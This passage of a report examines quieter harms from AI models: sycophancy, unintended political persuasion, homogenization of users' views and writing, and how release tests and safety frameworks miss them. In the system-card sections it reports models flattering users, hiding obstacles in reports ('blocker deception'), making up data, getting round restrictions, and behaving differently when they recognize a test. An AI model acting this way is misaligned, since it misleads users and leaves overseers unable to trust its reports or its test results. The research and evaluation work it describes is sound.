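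Aldahoul and colleagues found clear slants in models, but ordinary conversations with those models did not measurably change people's opinions. A bad score for slant may still be worth fixing for fairness, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind.

### Looking for a one-point shift

Finding out whether readers change their minds takes an experiment, and for small effects it has to be enormous. Suppose half of voters would support rent control without an assistant's help, and 51% would support it after using one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, a trial needs about

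$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.50\times0.50+0.51\times0.49\,\right]}{(0.01)^2} \approx 39{,}200$$

people in each of its two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The part in square brackets measures how much individual votes vary, and the denominator is the square of the shift. Because of that square, halving the shift to half a point raises the requirement to about 157,000 people per group, while a 10-point shift needs fewer than 400.

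With only 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would make the groups differ by more than 2.2 points about a third of the time, which would easily hide a real difference of one point. A trial large enough to detect that difference reliably would need slightly more people than the 76,977 who took part in Hackenburg's three studies combined.

Asking people's opinions beforehand can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. If earlier ratings on a 0-to-100 scale predict 90% of the variation in later ones, the study needs only a tenth as many people. This is how Potter and colleagues could detect shifts of about two points with a few hundred people per group. An average rise of two points could come from many people becoming slightly warmer toward a candidate they still won't vote for, so it does not mean that 2% of people changed their vote.

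A one-point shift in votes is small in an experiment, but if 100 million people used the same assistant to think through the same question, it would change a million minds, enough to decide a close election. This assumes that all 100 million people ask the assistant about that question and that other influences don't cancel the effect.

Reading conversations one at a time would not reveal opinion change caused by a chatbot, because a transcript can't show how the user would have voted without the conversation. If, out of every 100 voters who asked about rent control, 50 would have supported it anyway and one changed her mind, all 51 conversations might end with the user thanking the assistant and saying she will vote yes. A reader could not tell which of the 51 had been persuaded.

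A company could randomly give users one of two versions of its model and survey them later. That would show whether one version changes users' opinions more than the other, but not whether both shift opinions in the same direction. Potter and colleagues ask what companies should do about influence from routine conversations that break no terms of service. OpenAI relies on usage policies, which don't answer that question.

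### Informing and manipulating

An assistant that never changes anyone's mind would be the wrong goal, because it could not correct a tenant who has a deadline wrong. Potter and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and others in which GPT-4 talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell significantly and stayed lower for more than two months. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers had a chatbot play either a member of the participant's party who disagreed with that party or a member of the other party who agreed with the participant. Talking to these unexpected partisans made people less polarized. In both cases, researchers had directed the models toward a goal, so the results show that deliberate influence can be good, but not that accidental influence usually is.

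A user who feels she has weighed the facts may still have been misinformed by a chatbot. In Hackenburg's results, the most persuasive chatbots presented the most apparent evidence, and much of it was wrong. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots were equally persuasive whether they told the truth or lied. These findings make it harder to separate informing from manipulating by asking whether the model changed someone's mind with evidence.

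Accuracy alone isn't enough either, as the voter with her six true points shows. Another useful test is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. In Aldahoul's experiment, models instructed to argue moved people toward the conservative or liberal side, depending on the instruction. A method that works in both directions leads people to the truth only when the person directing it has picked the right side. The conspiracy experiments did good because the researchers chose false beliefs to argue against. Nobody has made that choice for an ordinary assistant, and its lean may be right on some issues and wrong on others.

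Openness is another possible dividing line, because people may make allowances for influence they know about, but the evidence is mixed. Lin's participants knew what the chatbot was doing and still changed their views, and warning users of the slanted writing assistant did not reduce its influence on them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a warning did reduce a chatbot's influence, but that chatbot was correcting people's misconceptions. Participants who had been told that the model was politically biased found it less persuasive, and also trusted chatbots less in general.

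On a question like rent control, where informed people disagree, a developer could check whether supporters and opponents would each recognize their own best arguments in the chatbot's answer. Applying the same standard to a conspiracy theory would be misleading, because the theory doesn't deserve half the space. Someone at the company therefore has to decide which questions are open, and that decision will influence users too.

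## Homogenization of views and writing

Suppose an assistant didn't favor either side on rent control and gave every voter the same balanced answer. Average opinion might not move, but supporters and opponents could both drift toward the assistant's position and start repeating its points. Researchers look for this loss of variety by checking whether one model gives much the same answer every time, whether models from different companies give similar answers, and whether their users' views and writing converge. Repetitive answers matter mainly if users become more alike too, which may not happen because users can ignore or rewrite them.

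### Sameness within and between models

The best-known evidence about the models themselves is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4 and put 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times per model. A separate program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing two embeddings gives a score close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

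When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Jiang and colleagues call those pairs a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a tone, so they score higher even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs answering the same request with plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*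 passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggested.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if asked the same thing. The researchers tried paying people online to write metaphors, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

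*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words instead of using similarity scores. The models named "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. Parikh also compared the models' answers with earlier research in which people named members of a category, and found that the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories.

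Models also tend to make the same political and social arguments, where similarity may do more harm than in answers like "oak". *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by models from five companies with 1,039 essays that people had written for New York Times debates. In groups of equal size, 65.3% of the human essays made a main argument that no other essay in the group made, compared with 3.4% of the model essays. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. The newspaper had invited its contributors, presumably in part because they disagreed, so essays by a random group of people would probably have been less varied than theirs.

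### Why the answers narrow

A model learns to predict likely text, so it starts out favoring common ideas. Word frequency explains only part of this. Parikh calculated that choosing among the models' answers in proportion to each word's frequency would produce the top answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models acquire their favorite metaphors in pre-training and that post-training brings them out. They trained a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it only the format. The model then settled on a favorite comparison for four of five topics, none of which had appeared in those metaphors. When the researchers added a single example calling time a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It took five to seven copies of an implausible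 comparison for the model to adopt it, while one copy of an existing favorite made that favorite more dominant.

Post-training can narrow a model's answers a great deal. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of OLMo 3 through each stage. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning on examples written by two other models. A later version, retrained on material from more sources, recovered a median of 40% of the loss. Vocabulary often became more varied even as meaning narrowed, so differently worded answers can have the same meaning.

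Human ratings may add to the effect. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), raters systematically prefer familiar text. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, and familiarity adds 2β to the reward for those answers. Under the formula for reward training in the section on sycophancy, training would raise their share to about 92%.

It is less clear why different companies' models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data, or train on text generated by other companies' models, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check this. Whatever the cause, people who once asked different friends or read different books may now get the same few answers.

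### Experiments on the people who use them

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers who didn't know which writers had help rated the assisted stories as more novel and better suited to publication, but those stories also resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

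Sometimes one group's style displaces another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favorite food or festival, some of them with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The Americans lost less of their own style and gained more in efficiency.

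How much an AI assistant narrows the range of people's ideas depends on when they use it. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Those who were first shown five AI suggestions produced a less varied set of metaphors than people working alone. Those who thought of their own metaphor and then got AI help explaining it had ideas nearly as varied as those of people working alone, but their explanations were more alike in style. Among people working alone, those writing in a second language had the most varied ideas, but this advantage was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas.

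In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote short essays alone, with one assistant or with two. A single assistant made the essays better and their ideas slightly more alike.

Assistants may also make the views people express more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let a model write much of the essay took a neutral position 69% more often than those without one, while light users wrote much like the unaided group. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and people with weak opinions may have relied on it most. A second test avoided this problem by having three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the essays in similar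 ways, whereas the students' own revisions had varied widely. The models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when told only to fix the grammar.

There is some evidence that assistants also make people's reasoning more alike. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with an assistant clustered around fewer strategies for algorithmic problems, even among correct solutions, but not when they designed larger systems. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes an opinion paper in which researchers at the University of Southern California argue more broadly that chatbots are standardizing how people think. Most of these experiments measured what people produced while using the assistant, so they don't show a lasting change in how people think.

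### Two calculations

A small pull toward one position can noticeably reduce disagreement. Suppose people rate rent control from 0 to 100, and everyone moves a tenth of the way from their own opinion, *x*, toward the model's position, *m*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,x + 0.1\,m, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x_{\text{new}}) = 0.9^2\,\operatorname{Var}(x) = 0.81\,\operatorname{Var}(x)$$

If each person's opinion moves a tenth of the way toward a language model's position, the variance, a measure of how spread out opinions are, falls by 19%. The size of the fall doesn't depend on the model's position, because that position is the same for everyone. If it is 50, a person at 20 moves to 23 and a person at 80 moves to 77. If the average opinion was also 50, it doesn't change, and an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect.

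The calculation assumes that everyone hears the same thing, and they may not. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study adjusted what they wrote to match the user's politics. Such an assistant has a different *m* for each side and could push people further apart. By contrast, in a simulation described in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled like-minded groups away from the extremes. A company that made its assistant less sycophantic might therefore also make its users more alike.

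Variety also matters because people's mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 100 people estimate how much rent control would change rents, and the town uses their average. If their errors are unrelated, the overestimates and underestimates largely offset each other. Errors that come from a shared source do not. When *n* people's errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

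$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{100}{1+99\times0.2} \approx 4.8$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 people are worth about five, and adding a million more would not get the group past five. Even if the assistant also halved the variance of each person's errors, the group would be only as reliable as about ten independent people without an assistant.

The 0.2 is a hypothetical figure. People who read the same newspapers already share some errors, so the real loss from using the same assistant would be smaller than a fall from 100 to five.

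### Why nobody complains

Most people in these experiments had reason to be pleased with the result.

| Experiment | For the individual | Across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, up to five AI ideas | Stories rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful | Similarity rose by 8.9% of the range found among unaided stories |
| Dong and Yakura, AI ideas first | Metaphors rated 3 to 4 points out of 100 higher for aptness and explanation | Average similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.46 among native speakers and from 0.40 to 0.45 among others |
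| Kumar and colleagues, one assistant | Quality rose by 0.33 on a five-point scale | Average similarity of ideas rose from 0.735 to 0.748 |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy use | As satisfied as unaided writers, though they found the essay less creative and less in their own voice | Neutral essays 69% more common |

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves the group worse off. A student who turned down the assistant would hand in a weaker essay and barely affect how varied everyone else's essays were. The loss of variety hurts people who need it, such as admissions officers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

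The officer might notice the sameness but would have no particular essay to report. As with the tenant's wrong deadline, there is no account to ban, and here there may also be no false sentence to correct. The company could see the pattern only by comparing many users' conversations, and it may not have assigned anyone to do that.

### When sameness is harmless

Losing variety in models' answers is good when the lost answers were wrong. For example, tenants in the same town who ask about the deposit deadline should all get the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. On one set of programming problems, narrowing among correct solutions made up only 38% of the lost variety, but on a test of following instructions it made up 83%. People's views can also converge because they have learned something. In *DeliberationBench*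 (2026), conversations with models shifted the beliefs of 4,088 Americans in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which people study and discuss an issue before answering.

Textbooks and search engines also standardize what people know, but a search page at least offers several sources. Parikh cites work by Wright and others in which all 27 models tested gave less diverse information than a web search. A textbook is also public, so a critic can read it and publish a reply, which is harder to do for an argument that a million people have each read in a private chat.

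### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by most measures, and the best ones cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. When Kim and colleagues asked models for a deliberately diverse set of essays, a typical model covered about half of the main arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 74%, but they were much better at finding arguments made by several people than arguments made by only one.

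Another technique is verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several answers with a probability for each, and one is picked at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did no better overall than asking for many answers. Developers can also make a model's word choices more random by raising its "temperature" setting. When Dong and Yakura tried this with simulated writers, only one setting got past the plateau that the others reached, and about one word in seven of its output was gibberish.

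Changing how people work with the assistant looks more promising. Dong and Yakura's results support having people come up with their own ideas before the AI helps. Kumar and colleagues gave some writers both Claude and ChatGPT, in different roles, and the ideas in their essays were about as varied as those of people working alone. However, the difference in variety between using two assistants and using one fell just short of statistical significance, and more people using two felt overwhelmed or confused.

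Users have little reason to do extra work for the sake of the group, so a remedy built into the model would reach more of them. Broader training data helped OLMo 3, and *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method that preserved variety in mathematics and coding. Keeping variety without losing quality can be hard. Versions of OLMo 3 that skipped the usual fine-tuning kept nearly all the base model's variety in creative writing, but their stories were no better than the base model's, while stories from the fully trained versions beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Training on preferences may also undo developers' efforts to keep variety, because the preference evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favored the more common arguments.

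## What a model must pass before release

Some of the tests that developers run before releasing a model could catch the harms described so far, but a bad result protects users only if the company acts on it. The company holds back a model that fails a launch-blocking evaluation. Other evaluations only track progress, so a model can do badly on them and still reach the public. After OpenAI released and then withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it gave an unusually frank account of how it had used both kinds.

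### How the flattering update passed

The update combined changes including fresher data, a different way of using ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had looked at the changes one at a time, and each seemed to be an improvement. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

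As an invented example, suppose an honest correction normally earns 0.30 more reward than an agreeable answer, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12. The correction is still ahead by 0.18 after any one change, but all three together put the agreeable answer ahead by 0.06, and training starts to favor it.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual reviews. Tests on fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The small number of ordinary users who tried the update seemed to like it.

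OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but the company described them as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Much like the work of the threat-intelligence teams, the tests that could block a launch therefore mostly didn't cover misinformation that a model gives to well-meaning users.

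No release test for OpenAI's GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. People at the company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either. Some of them worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good test results and happy users, and launched the update.

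OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision. It is understandable, since a company that held back every update that seemed odd to someone would release very few. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to like sycophantic answers, as Cheng and colleagues found, and a trial that measures liking will favor a sycophantic model. Enrolling more users would not have removed that bias and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

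The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the incident.

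OpenAI noticed within days because the flattery was blatant. A model only slightly more agreeable than its predecessor could have passed the same tests and might never have drawn enough attention for anyone to withdraw it.

### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025 OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones.

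OpenAI's promise to block a release based on testers' impressions is the most important, because it might have stopped the April update. But OpenAI didn't say how bad a result would have to be to block a release, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept its word. They can see what the company measures in the "system card" it publishes with each major model, which describes the safety tests and many of the results.

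### Hallucination in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) devotes a chapter to hallucination. The test uses ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

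OpenAI warns that it chose conversations where errors were likely, so the results don't show how often the model errs in everyday use. They also leave out errors that users miss, such as the tenant's wrong deadline.

Choosing conversations this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get a different 5% of questions wrong. The company collects 1,000 errors that users flagged in the first model and runs both models on those questions. The first repeats 600 of its mistakes, while the second gets only 50 wrong. The second looks twelve times better, even though the two are equally accurate. The bias would be smaller if the flagged conversations came from models older than both, but OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models". The improvement is probably still real, since Queen and Zou also found that newer models fabricate less.

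Some of the deception tests also concern false statements. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final answer doesn't mention that it couldn't search. Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra when both reasoned for as long as they could. Sol also misreported its work about four times as often as Astra in coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's models hid mistakes or made up data.

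Health answers are scored separately. On a test built around clinicians' use, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI deducts points for long answers because a longer answer has more chances to meet the graders' criteria without being more useful. Without this deduction, Astra would have scored 68.2.

The hallucination chapter compares Astra with older models but sets no maximum error rate. A developer can therefore report steady progress without saying which result would stop a release.

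### The other three harms

OpenAI started measuring sycophancy after the GPT-4o incident. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering (lower is better). But GPT-5 still did badly on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, as described in the section on sycophancy.

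The table of contents of OpenAI's Astra card lists no heading for sycophancy in the chapters on model safety, health, hallucination, alignment or monitoring, though the company may still test for it internally. The nearest published result is for emotional reliance, where simulated users try to draw the model into bad answers over a long conversation. Astra did better than Sol on this test. Publishing this result partly fulfils a promise by OpenAI. In May 2025 its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, but by October the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included benchmarks for it. A model that avoids encouraging dependence can still be sycophantic, for example by telling the tenant that she was right to shout at her landlord.

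Those chapters have no heading for unintended persuasion or homogenization either. OpenAI's test of political slant comes closest to covering unintended persuasion, but it measures the model's answers, not their effect on readers' opinions. Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list tests similar to Astra's, again including hallucination, mental health and deception.

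| Harm | Published measurement by OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Conversations in which users had flagged errors | Substantially fewer errors for Astra than for Sol |
| Sycophancy | A score for GPT-5; no heading in the main safety chapters of the Astra card | 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o |
| Unintended persuasion | Political slant of answers, but not change in users' opinions | No measure of effect on users |
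| Homogenization | No heading in the main safety chapters of the Astra card | None |

### What Anthropic and Google test

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for two kinds of hallucination, as well as tests of whether the model accepts false premises or gives in under pressure. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. Anthropic's broadest test of behavior, an automated audit, ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a* of the same summary.

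Anthropic also reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026). A relative improvement doesn't measure how much sycophancy remains. Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, still often gave in during SPINE's long arguments.

Google tends to present factual accuracy as a capability. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed a test of factual questions alongside mathematics and coding benchmarks. Google also said at launch that the model was less sycophantic. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless did worse than Claude Sonnet 5 in SPINE's conversations about false assumptions.

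### When a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not strong evidence about the model either way.

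A model's ability to detect a test matters less for hallucination, because detecting a test doesn't give it facts it lacks. It could matter a good deal for sycophancy, because a model may be able to disagree with users when it detects a test and flatter them otherwise.

OpenAI has a partial remedy called deployment simulation. It gave Astra and Sol 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitoring program to look for misbehavior. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. A company could do the same with past chats in which users disputed a correct answer, and count how often the old and new models abandon that answer. This would reveal a change in sycophancy before release, without relying on whether users liked the answers.

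### Has a bad result ever stopped a release?

There is no public record of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stopping a release because of any of the four harms. (OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update only after it had reached users.) The companies may still have stopped one, since they can retrain a model that does badly and never mention it.

OpenAI has shown that it can make a launch depend on tests of a model's behavior. It introduced alignment tests that Astra had to go through before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. It did so partly because of the model's hacking ability, and after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The alignment tests in Astra's system card mostly concern agents that get around restrictions or misreport their work. These problems have little to do with whether a tenant who asks about a deadline gets the right one.

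The release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 tests the promise more directly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both versions did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. These omissions may lead a user to think the work is in better shape than it is. OpenAI calls this behavior "blocker deception" and covers it in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

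OpenAI released the models anyway, so a worse score on a form of honesty was evidently not enough to stop the launch. It did disclose the result, and it may have considered the problem and judged it tolerable, which would be consistent with the promise of 2025. Some developers who tried GPT-6.2 also complained of more hallucinations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). First impressions like these can't replace a measured error rate, but the doubts of OpenAI's own testers in April 2025 couldn't either, and those doubts turned out to be right.

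### The Model Spec

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models on many examples of how the document's principles apply, and the experts who do the hands-on checks know it well. The update still passed because no release test checked for sycophancy. In its account of the incident, OpenAI conceded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them.

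The Model Spec suits these harms better than a rule about catastrophes does, because it sets no minimum level of damage, so a single flattering answer can violate it. It helps less with homogenization, since a million essays could each follow every rule and still make the same argument. The missing pass marks matter more because OpenAI both writes the rules and decides how many violations it will accept in a finished model.

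### What the safety frameworks cover

AI companies apply their strictest release rules to dangers much larger than misinformation. They publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for one of these, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

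The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk with its own thresholds. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion there on 15 April 2025, ten days before the flattering GPT-4o update finished rolling out. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

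The limits on campaigning and the misuse investigations both concern what users do. So does the ban OpenAI referred to when it cited the Model Spec, which is on using its products to manipulate political views. None of these applies to a voter who asks an honest question about rent control and gets a lopsided answer. Only the Model Spec's general rules for answers cover her case, so the question is again whether anyone tests models against those rules before release.

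### Can a small harm be severe enough?

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that it handles lesser harms elsewhere. A risk must also meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it.

A small harm can reach the required size if enough people suffer it. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users would suffer grave harm each year anyway, and that an overly agreeable model raises this to 11. Among 500 million users, that would be 5,000 more people a year. The economic threshold of $200 billion is harder to reach. If bad answers cost each of those users $10, the total would be $5 billion, so reaching the threshold would take a loss of $400 per user.

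Measuring such a small increase is a much bigger problem. With the same formula as for the one-point shift in votes, a trial would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.00010\times0.99990+0.00011\times0.99989\,\right]}{(0.00001)^2} \approx 16{,}500{,}000$$

people in each of its two groups, followed for a year. A company with 500 million users has that many people, but it could not run the trial before release, and deliberately giving half of them a model that it suspected of causing grave harm would be unethical.

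| OpenAI's criterion | A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon | A model that gravely harms one more user in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Yes | Yes, through bad advice or encouragement |
| Measurable: tests of the model can closely track the risk | OpenAI thinks so | Hardly, since the effect shows only in very large groups of users |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, if the company adds up the cases |
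| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Arguable; bad advice is old, but a single adviser with 500 million users is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Doubtful, because the harm builds up slowly and the company can withdraw the model |

Whatever its total size, a slow, widespread harm is unlikely to meet both the measurability criterion and the last one, that the harm be irremediable. If a company can detect the harm, it can usually correct the model before most of the damage is done, so the harm isn't irremediable. If it can't detect the harm, nobody will correct the model, but then the risk isn't measurable.

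The definition also leaves out changes in opinion, because it counts only deaths, injuries and money. If an assistant accidentally shifted a million votes and changed the result of an election, the effect would be hard to undo, but the framework has no unit for measuring it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a lower threshold for severe harm (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The $5 billion in the example above would meet the dollar threshold, but it's unclear whether 500 million separate bad answers from one model would count as a single incident.

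The new document also lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behavior, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. An assistant that shifts opinions without anyone directing it doesn't fit this description, because no strategy or coordination is involved. Manipulation is the only one of the four categories without a scale of risk levels, and OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory.

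### Whether persuasion belongs in a safety framework

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion from the framework unconvincing. The original framework set its highest threshold at a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but argued that no such response could cope with a model at that threshold, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track a danger well before it arrives.

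The critics can also point to the framework itself. OpenAI created "Research Categories" for risks that don't yet qualify for full tracking, in some cases because it can't yet measure them rigorously. The five risks listed there include nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform on tests. Persuasion seems to belong there too, but OpenAI left it out.

Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. This suggests that at least one large developer thinks a threshold for manipulation is workable. But DeepMind's threshold is also about misuse and severe harm, so it would not cover ordinary conversations any better than OpenAI's old category did.

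OpenAI replies that many of these risks are easier to address by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because their success depends heavily on accounts, timing and audiences, and a test of the model alone can't show whether anyone will read the posts.

That argument is weaker against testing how persuasive a model is when someone tells it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this and found effects large enough to detect with a group of participants that a company could easily recruit before a major release. The company would at least learn whether an update had accidentally made the model more persuasive, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

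OpenAI's argument is strongest for the unintended influence of ordinary answers, because detecting a small shift in users' opinions requires a very large trial, and few companies would run one before every update. But the monitoring OpenAI proposes instead mainly targets influence operations, so it would probably miss a small shift in honest users' opinions too.

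## Finding model-caused harm in live conversations

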